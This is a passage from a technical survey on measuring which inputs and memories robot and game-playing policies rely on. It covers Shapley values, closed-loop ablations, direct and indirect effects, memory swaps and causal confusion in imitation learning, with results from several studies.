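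Independent removal remains the more direct test of reliance. Conditional removal would still credit the written instruction for a robot that ignores it and infers the task from the objects on the table, as long as instructions and objects had always matched. If the two methods disagree, the best next step is an experiment that breaks the correlation but still produces a possible state, as moving the cheese in the maze did.

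These disputes are about v, not Shapley's formula. The axioms give a single answer only after someone has decided what the absence of an input means, a point *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes in its title.

### The cost of trying every combination

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the outcome for every subset of the inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and 36 have about 69 billion. Conditional removal also requires averaging over states for each subset, and measuring performance requires running a separate set of episodes for each one.

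The usual shortcut is permutation sampling, which starts with every input hidden, reveals them one by one in a random order and records each change. One pass through n inputs takes n + 1 evaluations and gives one sample for every input's share. In case A, a sample for the label is 0.8 or 0 with equal probability, so averaging over 100 random orders estimates its share of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.04. For twenty inputs, 100 orders need 2,100 evaluations instead of about a million. If each evaluation is a success rate measured over 100 episodes, that is still 210,000 episodes. Treating groups of inputs as single players, which the 2023 paper suggests for robotics and vision, reduces the number of evaluations much further, since five sensor groups have only 32 subsets.

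Sampling has to start again for every state and whenever the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by training neural networks. One network receives a state with some inputs masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Because the masked inputs are hidden from it, its best prediction is the average of those probabilities over states that match the visible inputs, which is the conditional value the formula needs. Another network learns to output the shares of all inputs at once.

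The results could be checked against exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, or a typical error below 0.1. Replacing the first network with a single randomly drawn matching state halved the training time and gave more accurate shares. In versions with 24 to 36 inputs, the number of training updates hardly grew, but there were no exact values for comparison, so a low training error means only that the second network reproduces the first one's approximations.

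### Why this action and not another?

An input's Shapley value for one action's predicted return includes the input's effect on how good the situation is whichever action the agent takes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide up the difference between the predicted returns of the best action a* and an alternative a, Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a). They call the results counterfactual Shapley values. Another version compares the best action with the average over all actions.

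Because the shares are linear, an input's share of the difference between two moves is its share for one move minus its share for the other. In one corner of a small grid, the agent's two coordinates get 3.2 and 7.8 for the best move, moving right, and 3.2 and 5.8 for the next best. Subtracting gives counterfactual values of 0 and 2. The first coordinate's share is the same for both moves, so its apparent contribution disappears.

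This removes some irrelevant credit, as SARFA does for saliency maps, but the result still explains predictions. In this grid, moving right is the best action on every square outside the goal, so an agent could play perfectly without knowing either coordinate. The 2 credited to the second coordinate measures how much it contributes to the predicted advantage of moving right, but can't show that the agent uses it to choose an action. The method also trains a separate policy for each subset of inputs, so its scores combine predictions from several policies and may not describe the one being explained.

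## What happens when the policy keeps acting without the input?

When a policy keeps acting without an input, the damage over a whole episode can be much larger or smaller than the change in its first action. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) shows how large this difference can be, though Malili distorted a reading instead of removing it.

Malili trained simulated robot arms to imitate human demonstrations, one of which was picking up a can and placing it elsewhere. Random noise distorted the reading of the object's position during training, so the policies learned to rely on it less. They had a substitute, because people steer the arm towards the object, and the arm's own position therefore hints at where the object is. The trained policies gave the reading a weight of roughly

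α = V / (V + s²)

where s² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the error in the hint. For diffusion policies, which produce movements by gradually refining random noise, the typical error of the hint on the can task was about 7 mm. With noise of 12 mm, α is about 0.25. If the reading is suddenly wrong by 10 mm, the next action changes as if the can had moved only 2.5 mm.

Malili then kept the reading wrong by 10 mm for the whole episode. In all 15 policies that passed checks set in advance, the place where the gripper closed shifted by more than α times the error, and in eight it shifted by at least 80% of the error. In training, a person who could see the can moved the arm, so the arm's position was an independent hint about where the can was. Now the policy moves the arm, so its position already reflects the false reading. Suppose that each new estimate starts from the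 last one and moves a quarter of the way towards the reading. The error then grows from 2.5 mm to 4.4, 5.8 and 6.8 mm over the next three steps and keeps approaching 10 mm.

The diffusion policies that looked most robust in the one-step test were the least reliable in use. On the can task with perfect readings, policies trained without noise succeeded 100% of the time, while those trained with noise of 6, 12 and 24 mm succeeded 88%, 65% and 22% of the time. Since α fell as the training noise rose, the experiment can't show which of the two caused the failures.

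### Do small changes grow?

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, directly measured error growth on twelve simulated robot tasks by adding a small error to one action and comparing the robot's path with its path in an unaltered run from the same state. An error counted as growing if the fitted trend at least doubled it over the measuring period, and as shrinking if the trend at least halved it.

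In a lifting task, Goyal first replayed the remaining actions from a recording, so nothing could correct the error. Over 24 steps, the error clearly grew in 21% of the states tested and clearly shrank in none. Over 8 steps, it grew in 70%, because most of the growth came early and then levelled off. When the policy could react, it often stopped the clear growth but seldom undid the error. Goyal suggests that expert demonstrations give a policy little practice in recovering from mistakes. Because the results differed between 8 and 24 steps, anyone who reports an ablation's effect on a robot's path should say how many steps later they measured it.

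A large change in an action can also be harmless. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, notes that one-step scores often penalise valid alternatives. For example, they might penalise a car for waiting behind an obstacle that the human driver went round.

Both effects may be present in *Where to Look* (2026), which trained a model to move a camera to a target viewpoint. The model chose the expert's action in 72.1% of single decisions but completed only 9.4% of episodes, which took about 30 decisions each. If mismatches with the expert were independent and any one of them made the episode fail, the model would have completed about 0.005% of episodes. So either many mismatches did no lasting harm, or they were concentrated in the harder episodes.

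One-step and closed-loop tests sometimes agree. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between scores on four-second driving predictions and scores on full simulated routes. However, that comparison is between whole driving systems, and removing one input from a single system usually makes a smaller difference than switching systems. A deviation that doesn't matter over four seconds can also make a car miss a green light later.

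### Direct and total effects

After the first altered action, the policy sees different observations from those it would otherwise have seen. Any later difference in its behaviour mixes the missing input with the new situation. A small causal diagram separates them:

input removed → situation → outcome

input removed → outcome

Removing the input affects the rest of the run in two ways. The policy's earlier actions without the input have changed where the robot and the objects are, and the policy must still act without the input from that point on.

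*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives definitions that fit this problem. Y(input, situation) is the success rate from a given situation onwards. The situation is "normal" if the policy reached it with the input and "altered" if the policy reached it without the input.

Total effect = Y(missing, altered) − Y(present, normal)

Direct effect = Y(missing, normal) − Y(present, normal)

Indirect effect = Y(present, altered) − Y(present, normal)

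A one-step test measures an input's direct effect on the next action. Pearl points out that measuring such effects in medicine would require observing the same patient both with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. The equivalent comparison is easy in a simulator that can rewind, like the one in the maze experiments.

*Let It Be Simple* (2026) compares a robot policy with a version that receives no readings of the arm's own state. On observations recorded from demonstrations, the version without readings followed the demonstrated path as accurately as the full policy, probably because the cameras also show the arm. But when it controlled the robot, its success rate on LIBERO-Object was 18.2%, compared with 99.6% for the full policy.

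The researchers saved situations shortly before the grasp, some from successful runs of the full policy and some from failed runs of the version without readings. They restarted each policy from each kind of situation, 36 times per combination. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

| Policy | Normal situation | Altered situation |
|---|---|---|
| With arm readings | 100.0 | 94.4 |
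| Without arm readings | 38.9 | 5.6 |

The total effect is −94.4 points, the direct effect −61.1 and the indirect effect only −5.6. The full policy could rescue nearly all the failed runs, so most of the loss came from the missing readings rather than from unrecoverable situations.

The direct and indirect effects add up to −66.7, which leaves 27.7 points unexplained. This is the interaction term from the previous section. The full policy loses 5.6 points in an altered situation, but the policy without readings loses 33.3. The direct effect and this 33.3-point loss together make up the total. However, the researchers selected failed runs for the altered situations, so the 5.6% in the last cell is probably lower than it would be for typical runs. Each restarted run also lasts many steps, so the direct effect includes any new trouble the policy causes after the restart.

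*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar rule for changing one action when several decision-makers act in turn. It also shows that adding the two separate effects can give the wrong total. In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have had a 0.82 probability of success. Of this gain, 0.374 comes from how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and the other 0.446 from the change in the patient's condition.

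### Removing an input during one phase

A robot may need its wrist camera to grasp a cup but not to carry it. Masking the camera for the whole episode would not show this, so Kim and Park removed inputs one phase at a time in *IMPACT-VLA*. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the policy with all its inputs and keep one successful episode as a reference.
2. Divide the episode into phases at the points where the robot's actions change markedly. The policy outputs eight actions at a time, so a boundary can fall only between two batches.
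3. Pair each phase with each input. The inputs are an outside camera, a wrist camera, the arm's own state and the written instruction, so five phases give 20 units, such as "wrist camera in phase 2".
4. Choose some units to replace and run the episode again from the same start. An average image replaces a camera picture, average values replace the arm's state, and an empty text replaces the instruction. All other inputs come from the scene as it now is, not from the recording.
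5. Record whether the robot succeeds, repeat this for many combinations, and compute each unit's Shapley value.

Kim and Park estimated the Shapley values by permutation sampling with 128 random orders. For 20 units, this takes 2,688 episodes for each task and type of replacement. In an artificial problem with known answers, 128 orders kept the average error below 0.03.

Kim and Park applied the method to OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks. In 25 of them, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases. In tasks where the instruction determines the goal, for example, the instruction mattered most at the beginning, and the wrist camera and arm state became more important later. They counted tied inputs as jointly most important, and 55 of the 92 changes were partial, meaning at least one of the most important inputs remained so in the next phase.

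To test the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the one to five highest-ranked units and measured how much success fell. A high deletion score is therefore good here, unlike in the image tests described earlier. For insertion, they kept only the highest-ranked units and measured how much success returned.

| Ranking by | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values across all phases | 0.810 | 0.104 |
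| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Closed-loop leave-one-out scores | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The full method clearly beat scoring inputs by the immediate change in the action, so running the episodes revealed effects that the one-step test missed. Its advantage over the simpler closed-loop scores on deletion was too small to distinguish from chance. Leave-one-out needs only 21 conditions for 20 units, so it may be enough for finding the inputs whose loss would do the most harm. Leave-one-out did worse on insertion, but no method did well there, since the robot rarely succeeded with only a few units.

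The rankings also stayed fairly similar when the replacement changed. Rank correlations were 0.73 to 0.82, and the three highest-ranked units overlapped by 86% to 93% between any two of the four replacements.

### Recovering without returning to the path

Kim and Park also asked whether a later input can make up for the loss of an earlier one. They distinguish behavioural recovery, where the later input brings the arm back towards the reference path, from functional recovery, where the later input contributes more to success when the earlier one is missing than when it is present.

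Functional recovery occurred in 81.3% of the pairs of units that had seemed redundant in a first round of tests, and in 62.5% it occurred without behavioural recovery. The robot could evidently finish the task by another route. A researcher who measured only the distance from the original path would have counted these cases as damage.

An arm that returns to its path has not necessarily compensated for anything. Among control pairs with almost no interaction, behavioural recovery occurred in 50.0% but functional recovery in only 18.8%.

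The 81.3% is not independent evidence that the policy compensates, because the test for functional recovery uses nearly the same calculation as the test for redundancy, so redundant pairs should usually pass it. Kim and Park also found that replacing an early unit made a later unit's contribution 3.3 times as large, but this is limited evidence for the same reason. They calculated it only for pairs with a negative interaction, which are the pairs where the later unit contributes more when the early one is missing. Stronger evidence comes from new runs with 38 redundant pairs, in which the average interaction was still negative, at −0.066.

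All these results come from one policy in simulation, with one reference episode per task. A different successful episode could have different phases. The phase boundaries also stay at fixed times, so if an early replacement slows the robot down, it may still be reaching for the cup when the "grasping" phase begins.

### When losing an input helps

Removing an input can improve a policy's results. Freezing the string readings improved the violin network's results on the G string, and *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger improvement in games between simulated humanoid robots.

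In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned by playing against old versions of each other. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

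The researchers tested whether the runner was reacting to what it observed by masking the blocker, which meant replacing the blocker's joint positions in the runner's observation with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

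The runner needed to see an ordinary blocker, but seeing the adversarial one made it lose. The masked games also show that the adversarial blocker did not win simply by being good at getting in the way. Strange behaviour alone was not enough either, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the normal runner.

Whether the input is useful therefore depends on the opponents. Masking lowers the runner's win rate by 31 percentage points against the ordinary blocker and raises it by 85 against the adversarial one, so it would raise the overall win rate if more than about 27% of games were against the adversarial blocker. Gleave and colleagues note that an ideal decision-maker could never do worse on average with more information, because it could always ignore what doesn't help. A trained policy may not be able to ignore unhelpful input.

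### Is the difference larger than the noise?

A higher score after an ablation may also be due to chance. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) studies games that continue while the agent plans its move. A small "gating" policy decides whether to act at once or spend up to four frames planning. It receives the game observation, the time, and two outputs of the planner: a set of internal features and an estimate of the return. The researchers set each of these inputs to zero, one at a time, without changing the planner or the game. The table shows the average return.

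| Input set to zero | Pac-Man | Tetris | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2245.6 | 44.0 | 15.18 |
| Game observation | 2379.2 | 34.4 | 14.92 |
| Time | 1571.2 | 37.6 | 15.94 |
| Planner's features | 1812.6 | 33.2 | 15.66 |
| Planner's estimate | 2189.8 | 44.0 | 16.14 |

Without the game observation, the return fell by 22% in Tetris but rose by 6% in Pac-Man. The table has no error bars, but the study's main results also include the gating policy with all its inputs, which scored 2370 in Pac-Man, 45.6 in Tetris and 16.54 in Snake. The differences between these scores and the table's scores without an ablation give a rough idea of the noise. In Pac-Man the difference is 124, almost as much as the apparent gain of 134 from removing the observation. In Snake it is larger than the effect of any ablation. In Tetris the drop of 9.6 is six times the difference, so it is more likely to be real.

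In the Pac-Man experiment, the gating policy still received the planner's features, which also describe the current position. Even if the result is accurate, then, it doesn't show that the gating policy can do without information about the game. The planner also had access to the whole game throughout, so the ablation affected only the decision about how long to plan.

Muppidi and colleagues describe the Pac-Man policy as fairly robust to the loss of any single input, but removing the time input lowered its return by 30%. The policy normally plans less toward the end of an episode, so setting the time to zero may have made it plan too long there. The return alone can't confirm this, but counting the policy's planning choices with and without the time input would test it directly.

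Closed-loop tests need many episodes. If a robot succeeds about half the time, the difference in success rate between 100 episodes with an input and 100 independent episodes without it has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a drop of 10 points could easily be chance. Using the same random seeds in both conditions usually reduces this error. Repeating the unaltered condition with new seeds shows how large a difference can appear when nothing has changed.

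### Matching the outcome to the question

Return and success are good measures of whether a robot can work without a sensor, but they are less useful for finding out which task it is attempting. In *DeRail* (2026), some robots given the instruction "remain still" in place of their task carried out a different, recognisable task. These episodes counted as failures, although the behaviour was far from random. With altered camera images, a robot could also succeed by accidentally knocking something into the right place.

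| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does the input affect this decision? | Change in action probabilities on the same observation |
| Can the policy do its job without the input? | Success or return with the input missing throughout |
| When does the policy need the input? | Success with the input missing in one phase at a time |
| Does the missing input or the altered situation cause the failure? | Success after restarting from saved situations, with and without the input |
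| Does the input determine the goal? | Which object or place the policy goes to |
| Does the policy merely take another route? | Path and success, reported separately |

Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that return is only one possible outcome. People around a delivery robot may care more about how often it collides or how long it takes, and an ablation could change either without changing how many parcels arrive.

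## What if the policy remembers what was removed?

Many policies receive more than the current observation. Some get the last few frames. Others carry a recurrent state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step, or keep a bank of stored observations. A language-model agent can also store earlier information in notes to itself. If a researcher masks only the current frame, earlier copies of the information remain, so an input can look unimportant only because the policy has already stored it.

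The blur maps of Atari agents have this weakness because the blur affects only the latest frame. Greydanus and colleagues tested the memory separately. They shrank the whole memory vector by 1%, which slightly weakens it relative to the incoming picture, and measured how much the policy's output changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change peaked just before the ball met the paddle. The pattern in Space Invaders was less clear.

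Greydanus and colleagues doubted that their result meant the agents use their memory most at the moment of contact, since the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance then. One way to check would be to disturb the picture at the same steps. The test also changes every number in the vector by the same proportion, so it can show how strongly the memory affects the output, but not what the policy remembers.

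### Playing a fixed sequence

A policy may also do well without an input because it has learned a fixed sequence of moves. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, looked for such sequences in seven Atari games where the same moves always produce the same results. They converted each trained network into a finite-state machine, which is a list of memory states, each with an action, and rules for moving between them. Most states always led to the same next state, and the rest were decision points, where the next state depended on the observation.

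Decision points were rare. One Breakout machine had 2,479 states and four decision points, and one for Ms. Pac-Man had 728 states and 43 decision points. The researchers then removed branches one at a time, made the machine take the most common branch instead, and kept the change if the score did not fall. In all seven games they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, which left a fixed list of actions that did not depend on the screen.

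The Pong machine made only one real decision per point, which was which loop of moves to follow. It chose based on the ball's starting position, which differs slightly between odd and even rounds, although one loop was enough to win every point. An attention map for this decision highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The map was accurate, since the ball did affect the choice, but the choice did not affect the score. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who picks between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even.

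The same procedure left two decision points in a pole-balancing task. In a simulated moon landing, it left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another, so those policies did need their observations. The Atari games had no randomness, and when the researchers added some, the method produced machines too large to analyse. The Atari result still makes it more plausible that the Pong agent was executing a fixed series of moves, which was the earlier interpretation of its saliency maps.

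### A puck that disappears

In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) measured how well a policy's memory can compensate for the loss of an input. A simulated robot arm defends an air-hockey goal against a single shot. The policy receives the puck's position 50 times a second, but never its speed. The arm cannot move for the first 100 milliseconds. The puck then disappears from the observations for up to 400 milliseconds. The table gives the percentage of shots saved.

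| Policy | Puck always visible | Puck hidden for 400 ms |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 99.6 | 96.9 |
| Trained without memory | 90.7 | 33.3 |
| With memory, erased as the puck vanishes | – | 50.2 |

Masking the puck's position lowers the save rate of the policy with memory by only 2.7 points. Erasing its memory at the same moment lowers the rate by a further 45.8 points, from 96.0% in the matching run without erasure. The small drop from masking alone could therefore be misread as evidence that the policy barely needs the puck's position.

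Fan and Obst also built pairs of shots that show why the task requires memory. In each pair, the pucks reach nearly the same last visible point from different directions and continue towards opposite sides of the goal. When they vanish, the policy's observations are identical for both shots, so a deterministic policy without memory must begin with the same movement.

Several interventions can remove the stored copies, and each tests something different.

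| Intervention | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the current frame | Whether the newest copy adds anything to the stored ones | Earlier copies remain |
| Mask the input from the start of the episode | Whether the policy can do the task without ever receiving the input | The policy may reach quite different situations |
| Mask the input throughout the history | Whether this decision depends on the input, past or present | The resulting memory may be unlike any in training |
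| Reset the memory | Whether the decision needs anything from the past | Information from every input disappears at once |
| Swap in a memory from another episode | Whether the memory's contents determine the choice | The new memory may clash with the scene or happen to hold the right answer |

If the policy takes a stack of frames, the researcher has to cover the object in every frame. For a policy with a recurrent state, the researcher has to replay the recorded observations with the input masked, so that the network builds a new memory without it. The robot and the objects stay where they were, so the researcher can separate the effect of losing the information from the effect of the new situations that arise when the input is missing from the start.

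### Memory outside the network

Even a complete reset of a policy's memory can leave information behind, because the policy's past actions have changed the world. Déletang and colleagues studied an agent with no internal memory in a task that required it to remember a cue. They intervened on the agent's surroundings and showed that it used the nearest wall as a reminder.

Something similar may have happened in air hockey. Fan and Obst trained one policy that received only the last ten puck observations, covering about 200 milliseconds. It still saved 86.0% of shots when the puck was hidden for 400 milliseconds, by which time the last sighting had left its window. They could not determine what carried the information, but the arm's position is an obvious candidate.

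Na, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *T4CT*, measured how quickly a robot's posture can replace its memory as a record of its choice. In their simulated task, a coloured cue disappears and the robot must pick the matching cube from five. They trained a simple probe to identify the chosen cube from the current images and the robot's joint readings. The probe was right 20% of the time (chance) when the cubes appeared and 97% of the time two frames later, because the arm had begun to move towards one of them. Resetting the memory after that point might have no effect even if memory had determined the choice, so the reset has to come before the arm starts moving towards a cube.

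This also does little to teach policies to use their memory, since most training examples come from movements already under way. Na and colleagues point to another leak in a common training method, which teaches the network to recover a demonstrated action from a version mixed with noise. Even when half the mixture is noise, the mixture reveals the correct cube 81% of the time. On a real robot, they replaced the stored colour with a different one before the arm moved. A policy trained in the usual way reached for the new colour in only two of nine runs. Their own policy did so in all nine; it first has to predict the action from the observation and memory alone. The nine runs cover only three swaps, each repeated with three random draws.

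### Traces of irrelevant history

Stored information can also affect a policy when it should not. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten small games, each in one version that shows everything relevant and another that hides part of it. In the fully visible version, the current screen contains all the information needed to predict the return, so earlier screens should not matter. To test this, the researchers computed how strongly the value estimates Q at the end of a sequence respond to tiny changes in the screen o_t at each earlier step t:

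share of step t = ‖∂Q/∂o_t‖ / Σᵢ ‖∂Q/∂oᵢ‖

In the fully visible games, screens from the first two-thirds of an episode still accounted for a substantial share of the total. This happened with all seven kinds of memory tested, even though the networks had a direct connection that bypassed the memory. Wang and colleagues call the effect value smearing.

A share does not show how large the effect is in absolute terms, so the researchers also changed earlier frames directly. Adding noise to a single frame could change the action the policy preferred much later. Shuffling the first few frames could do the same, even though each was still a normal picture. Masking an object early in an episode may therefore disrupt the policy's behavior long afterwards, even if the object carried no useful information. Masking something irrelevant for the same number of steps is a sensible control.

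Masking can also change how much a policy uses its memory. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied robot policies that receive earlier camera frames along with the current one. They replaced a policy's internal record of the past with one from another episode and measured how much the predicted action changed, subtracting the change caused by random noise. In Octo-Small, which receives two frames, the effect in a middle layer rose from 0.087 to 0.141 when the current frame was completely black. Blurring or partly covering that frame made no significant difference. In CronusVLA, the effect of history fell from 0.050 to 0.036 under a black frame. A blackout test would therefore overstate Octo's ordinary use of history and understate CronusVLA's, though the two models' scales are not comparable.

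Liao and Cao also found that Octo's record of the past contained almost nothing that the current frame did not. A linear probe explained 39% of the variation in the previous scene, but only 2% of the part that could not be predicted from the current frame. This is unsurprising, because a slow-moving arm changes little between consecutive frames. A small effect of history in ordinary scenes is therefore weak evidence about whether the policy could use history when it matters. The study measured predicted actions on 250 recorded pairs of frames and did not run the policy on a robot.

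### Two pasts and one present

Testing whether memory guides a decision requires a moment when only the past shows which action is right. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) created such moments for their Counterfactual Memory Audit in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. In the Put Back task, a robot takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. Both trays are empty when the robot has to choose, so its current view doesn't show which one the block came from.

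The audit has four steps:

1. Scripted movements create two histories in which the block comes from different trays. The policy stores each history in its usual way.
2. Both histories end in the same state. The researchers verify that the images, joint readings, instruction and all other current inputs are exactly equal, and discard any pair that fails before they have seen an action.
3. The policy chooses an action with each memory, using the same random seed.
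4. The researchers score both actions against both pasts, once as if the block had come from the first tray and once as if it had come from the second.

They then ask four increasingly strict questions. Sensitivity asks whether a different memory changes the action at all. Choice asks whether the action heads for the tray that the memory indicates. Value asks whether the matching memory produces more physical progress towards the correct tray than the other memory does:

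U = ½ [V₀(A₀) − V₀(A₁) + V₁(A₁) − V₁(A₀)]

A₀ and A₁ are the actions chosen with the two memories, and V₀ and V₁ measure progress towards the correct tray under each past. A robot that always heads left makes good progress whenever left is correct, but it makes the same progress with either memory, so the terms cancel and U is zero. Reliability measures whether the policy chooses correctly with both memories in a pair and on every random seed.

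The main subject was Mem-0, a robot policy that keeps a bank of past observations. The researchers also audited it on Swap, a task in which the robot exchanges two identical blocks using a spare tray. They tested a late decision, after the robot had lifted a block and before it had chosen an empty tray.

| Measure | Put Back | Swap, late decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
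| Average size of the change | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Value, U | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

In Swap, the memory changed every movement but never the choice of tray. The policy was right half the time because it chose the same tray for both pasts, and that tray was correct for only one of them. The actions changed slightly more than in Put Back, so a test that measured only the size of the change would have ranked the two tasks in the wrong order.

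In Put Back, memory guided the choice on average, with 72.9% accuracy. A pair counts as fully reliable only if the policy makes all six decisions correctly (two memories with three seeds each). If errors were randomly distributed, about ten of the 64 pairs would be fully reliable. The actual number was 20, so the errors were concentrated in certain pairs. Accuracy was only 11.5% for one of the four tray positions and between 86.5% and 97.9% for the others. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the position independently, so they cannot say that it causes the errors.

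Mem-0 had succeeded in all 20 ordinary Put Back episodes before the audit. In an ordinary episode, the robot has time to correct a poor first movement, which may explain part of the gap. The scripted histories may also differ from those the policy produces itself.

The policy might be responding to an irrelevant difference between the two histories. To test this, the researchers took 48 pairs and added two mirror-image detours to each history, with different movements but the same number of memory updates and the same final state. The policy chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one detour and 75.7% after the other. The 90% confidence interval for the difference fell entirely within the limits the researchers had set in advance for a negligible difference. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, but it covers only those two detours.

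### Swapping memories while the robot acts

The audit scores one short burst of movement. Zhang and colleagues also replaced memories during ordinary Put Back episodes and let the robot continue, using both Mem-0 and a second policy, BridgeVLA++. When they reinserted the robot's own history, Mem-0 succeeded in 47 of 48 continuations and BridgeVLA++ in all 48. When they inserted a history with the opposite target, the robot went to the tray in that history in all 48 continuations of each policy, so none succeeded. The control with the robot's own history rules out the replacement procedure as the cause of these failures. The continuations are not all independent, because they come from 12 pairs of episodes for Mem-0 and 24 for BridgeVLA++.

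These results look much stronger than those of the audit, partly because of timing. In another test with Mem-0, the movements just after an early swap favoured neither tray, but every continuation later went to the tray in its memory. BridgeVLA++ likewise made no clear choice in any of its 96 audited decisions. A one-step test can therefore miss an effect of memory that appears only later in the episode.

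Clearing the memory is less informative than swapping it. In the same further test, Mem-0 succeeded in five of 24 episodes after an early clearing and six of 24 after a late one. These results show that it needed its memory, but they don't show what the memory contributed. A cleared memory also starts to refill at once. Mem-0 stores its last 30 observations and an "anchor" from earlier in the episode. After a clearing, the recent observations are replenished automatically, but the policy sets a new anchor from what it observes next. In 36 Swap episodes, Mem-0 succeeded in 26 without interference and six after a clearing. Restoring only the original anchor, which is 4,096 bytes, raised this to 20, the same as rebuilding the whole memory.

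The results on a physical two-armed robot were weak. Zhang and colleagues retrained Mem-0 for it and tested eight pairs of histories in each of two tasks, with 32 runs per task. In Put Back, the robot chose the correct tray in six runs, the wrong one in six, and neither in 19. In the second task, it had to pick out an object that had been lifted earlier, and it chose correctly in eight runs, wrongly in six, and made no selection in 17. No pair was correct in all four of its runs. Changing the random seed altered the robot's actions about nine times as much as swapping its memory did. Because the robot usually selected nothing, these runs provide little evidence about how it uses its memory, and mainly show that the audit is possible on real hardware.

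### Clearing, freezing or retraining

In *MemJev*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several interventions on the same robot system across 16 simulated tasks. In the system, a high-level model compresses the camera feed into a recurrent state and chooses the next subgoal, such as which cup to lift. A separate policy without memory carries out the movement.

In the "cleared" condition, the researchers rebuilt the state at every decision from only the last eight frames. In the "frozen" condition, the state kept any video demonstration shown at the start but stored nothing afterwards. In the "swapped" condition, they replaced the state with one from the corresponding point of another episode of the same task. They also trained a new model with no recurrent memory. The table gives success rates in percent.

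| Memory | All tasks | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Cleared | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Frozen | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Swapped | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
| Trained without memory | 38.2 | 41.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 |

Freezing ruined performance on the counting tasks, where the robot has to track its own repetitions, but hardly affected imitation, where the demonstration contains most of what the robot needs. An average over all tasks would have hidden this difference.

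Swapping harmed counting much less than freezing did, probably because another episode of the same task often contains nearly the right count at the same point. A swap is a strong test only if the two memories require different actions, as Zhang and colleagues ensured. *SReWAM* (2026) also took its replacement memories from the same task, in 971 simulated robot episodes. The original memory gave the highest success rate in all four groups of tasks, but a swap within the same task tests only the memory's episode-specific content.

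The model trained without memory did 11.4 points better than the one whose memory the researchers cleared, although both had only the last eight frames. Part of the damage from clearing the memory therefore probably comes from putting a trained model in an unfamiliar condition, as in the violin experiment. The effect is clearest in counting, where the model trained without memory scored 41.5% and the one with cleared memory scored 16.0%.

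Retraining a policy without memory also introduces a bias. Adding memory can make a network harder to train, so comparing the full model with one trained without memory can understate how much the stored information helps. Wang and colleagues found that every kind of memory they tested lowered the average return in fully visible games, where a policy doesn't need memory.

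## Which sensors do driving, walking and treatment policies depend on?

More information can make a policy worse, especially if the policy learns by imitation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from recorded images, a method called behavioural cloning. One network gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on.

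The light predicts braking well in the recordings, because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. When the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so a network that relies on the light may never start braking.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action made the policy better at predicting the expert's actions but worse at playing.

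The same pattern had already appeared in a study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that also received the car's recent positions predicted recorded driving better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove worse, covering a distance of 145 against the other network's 269 and averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

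### One network for every mask

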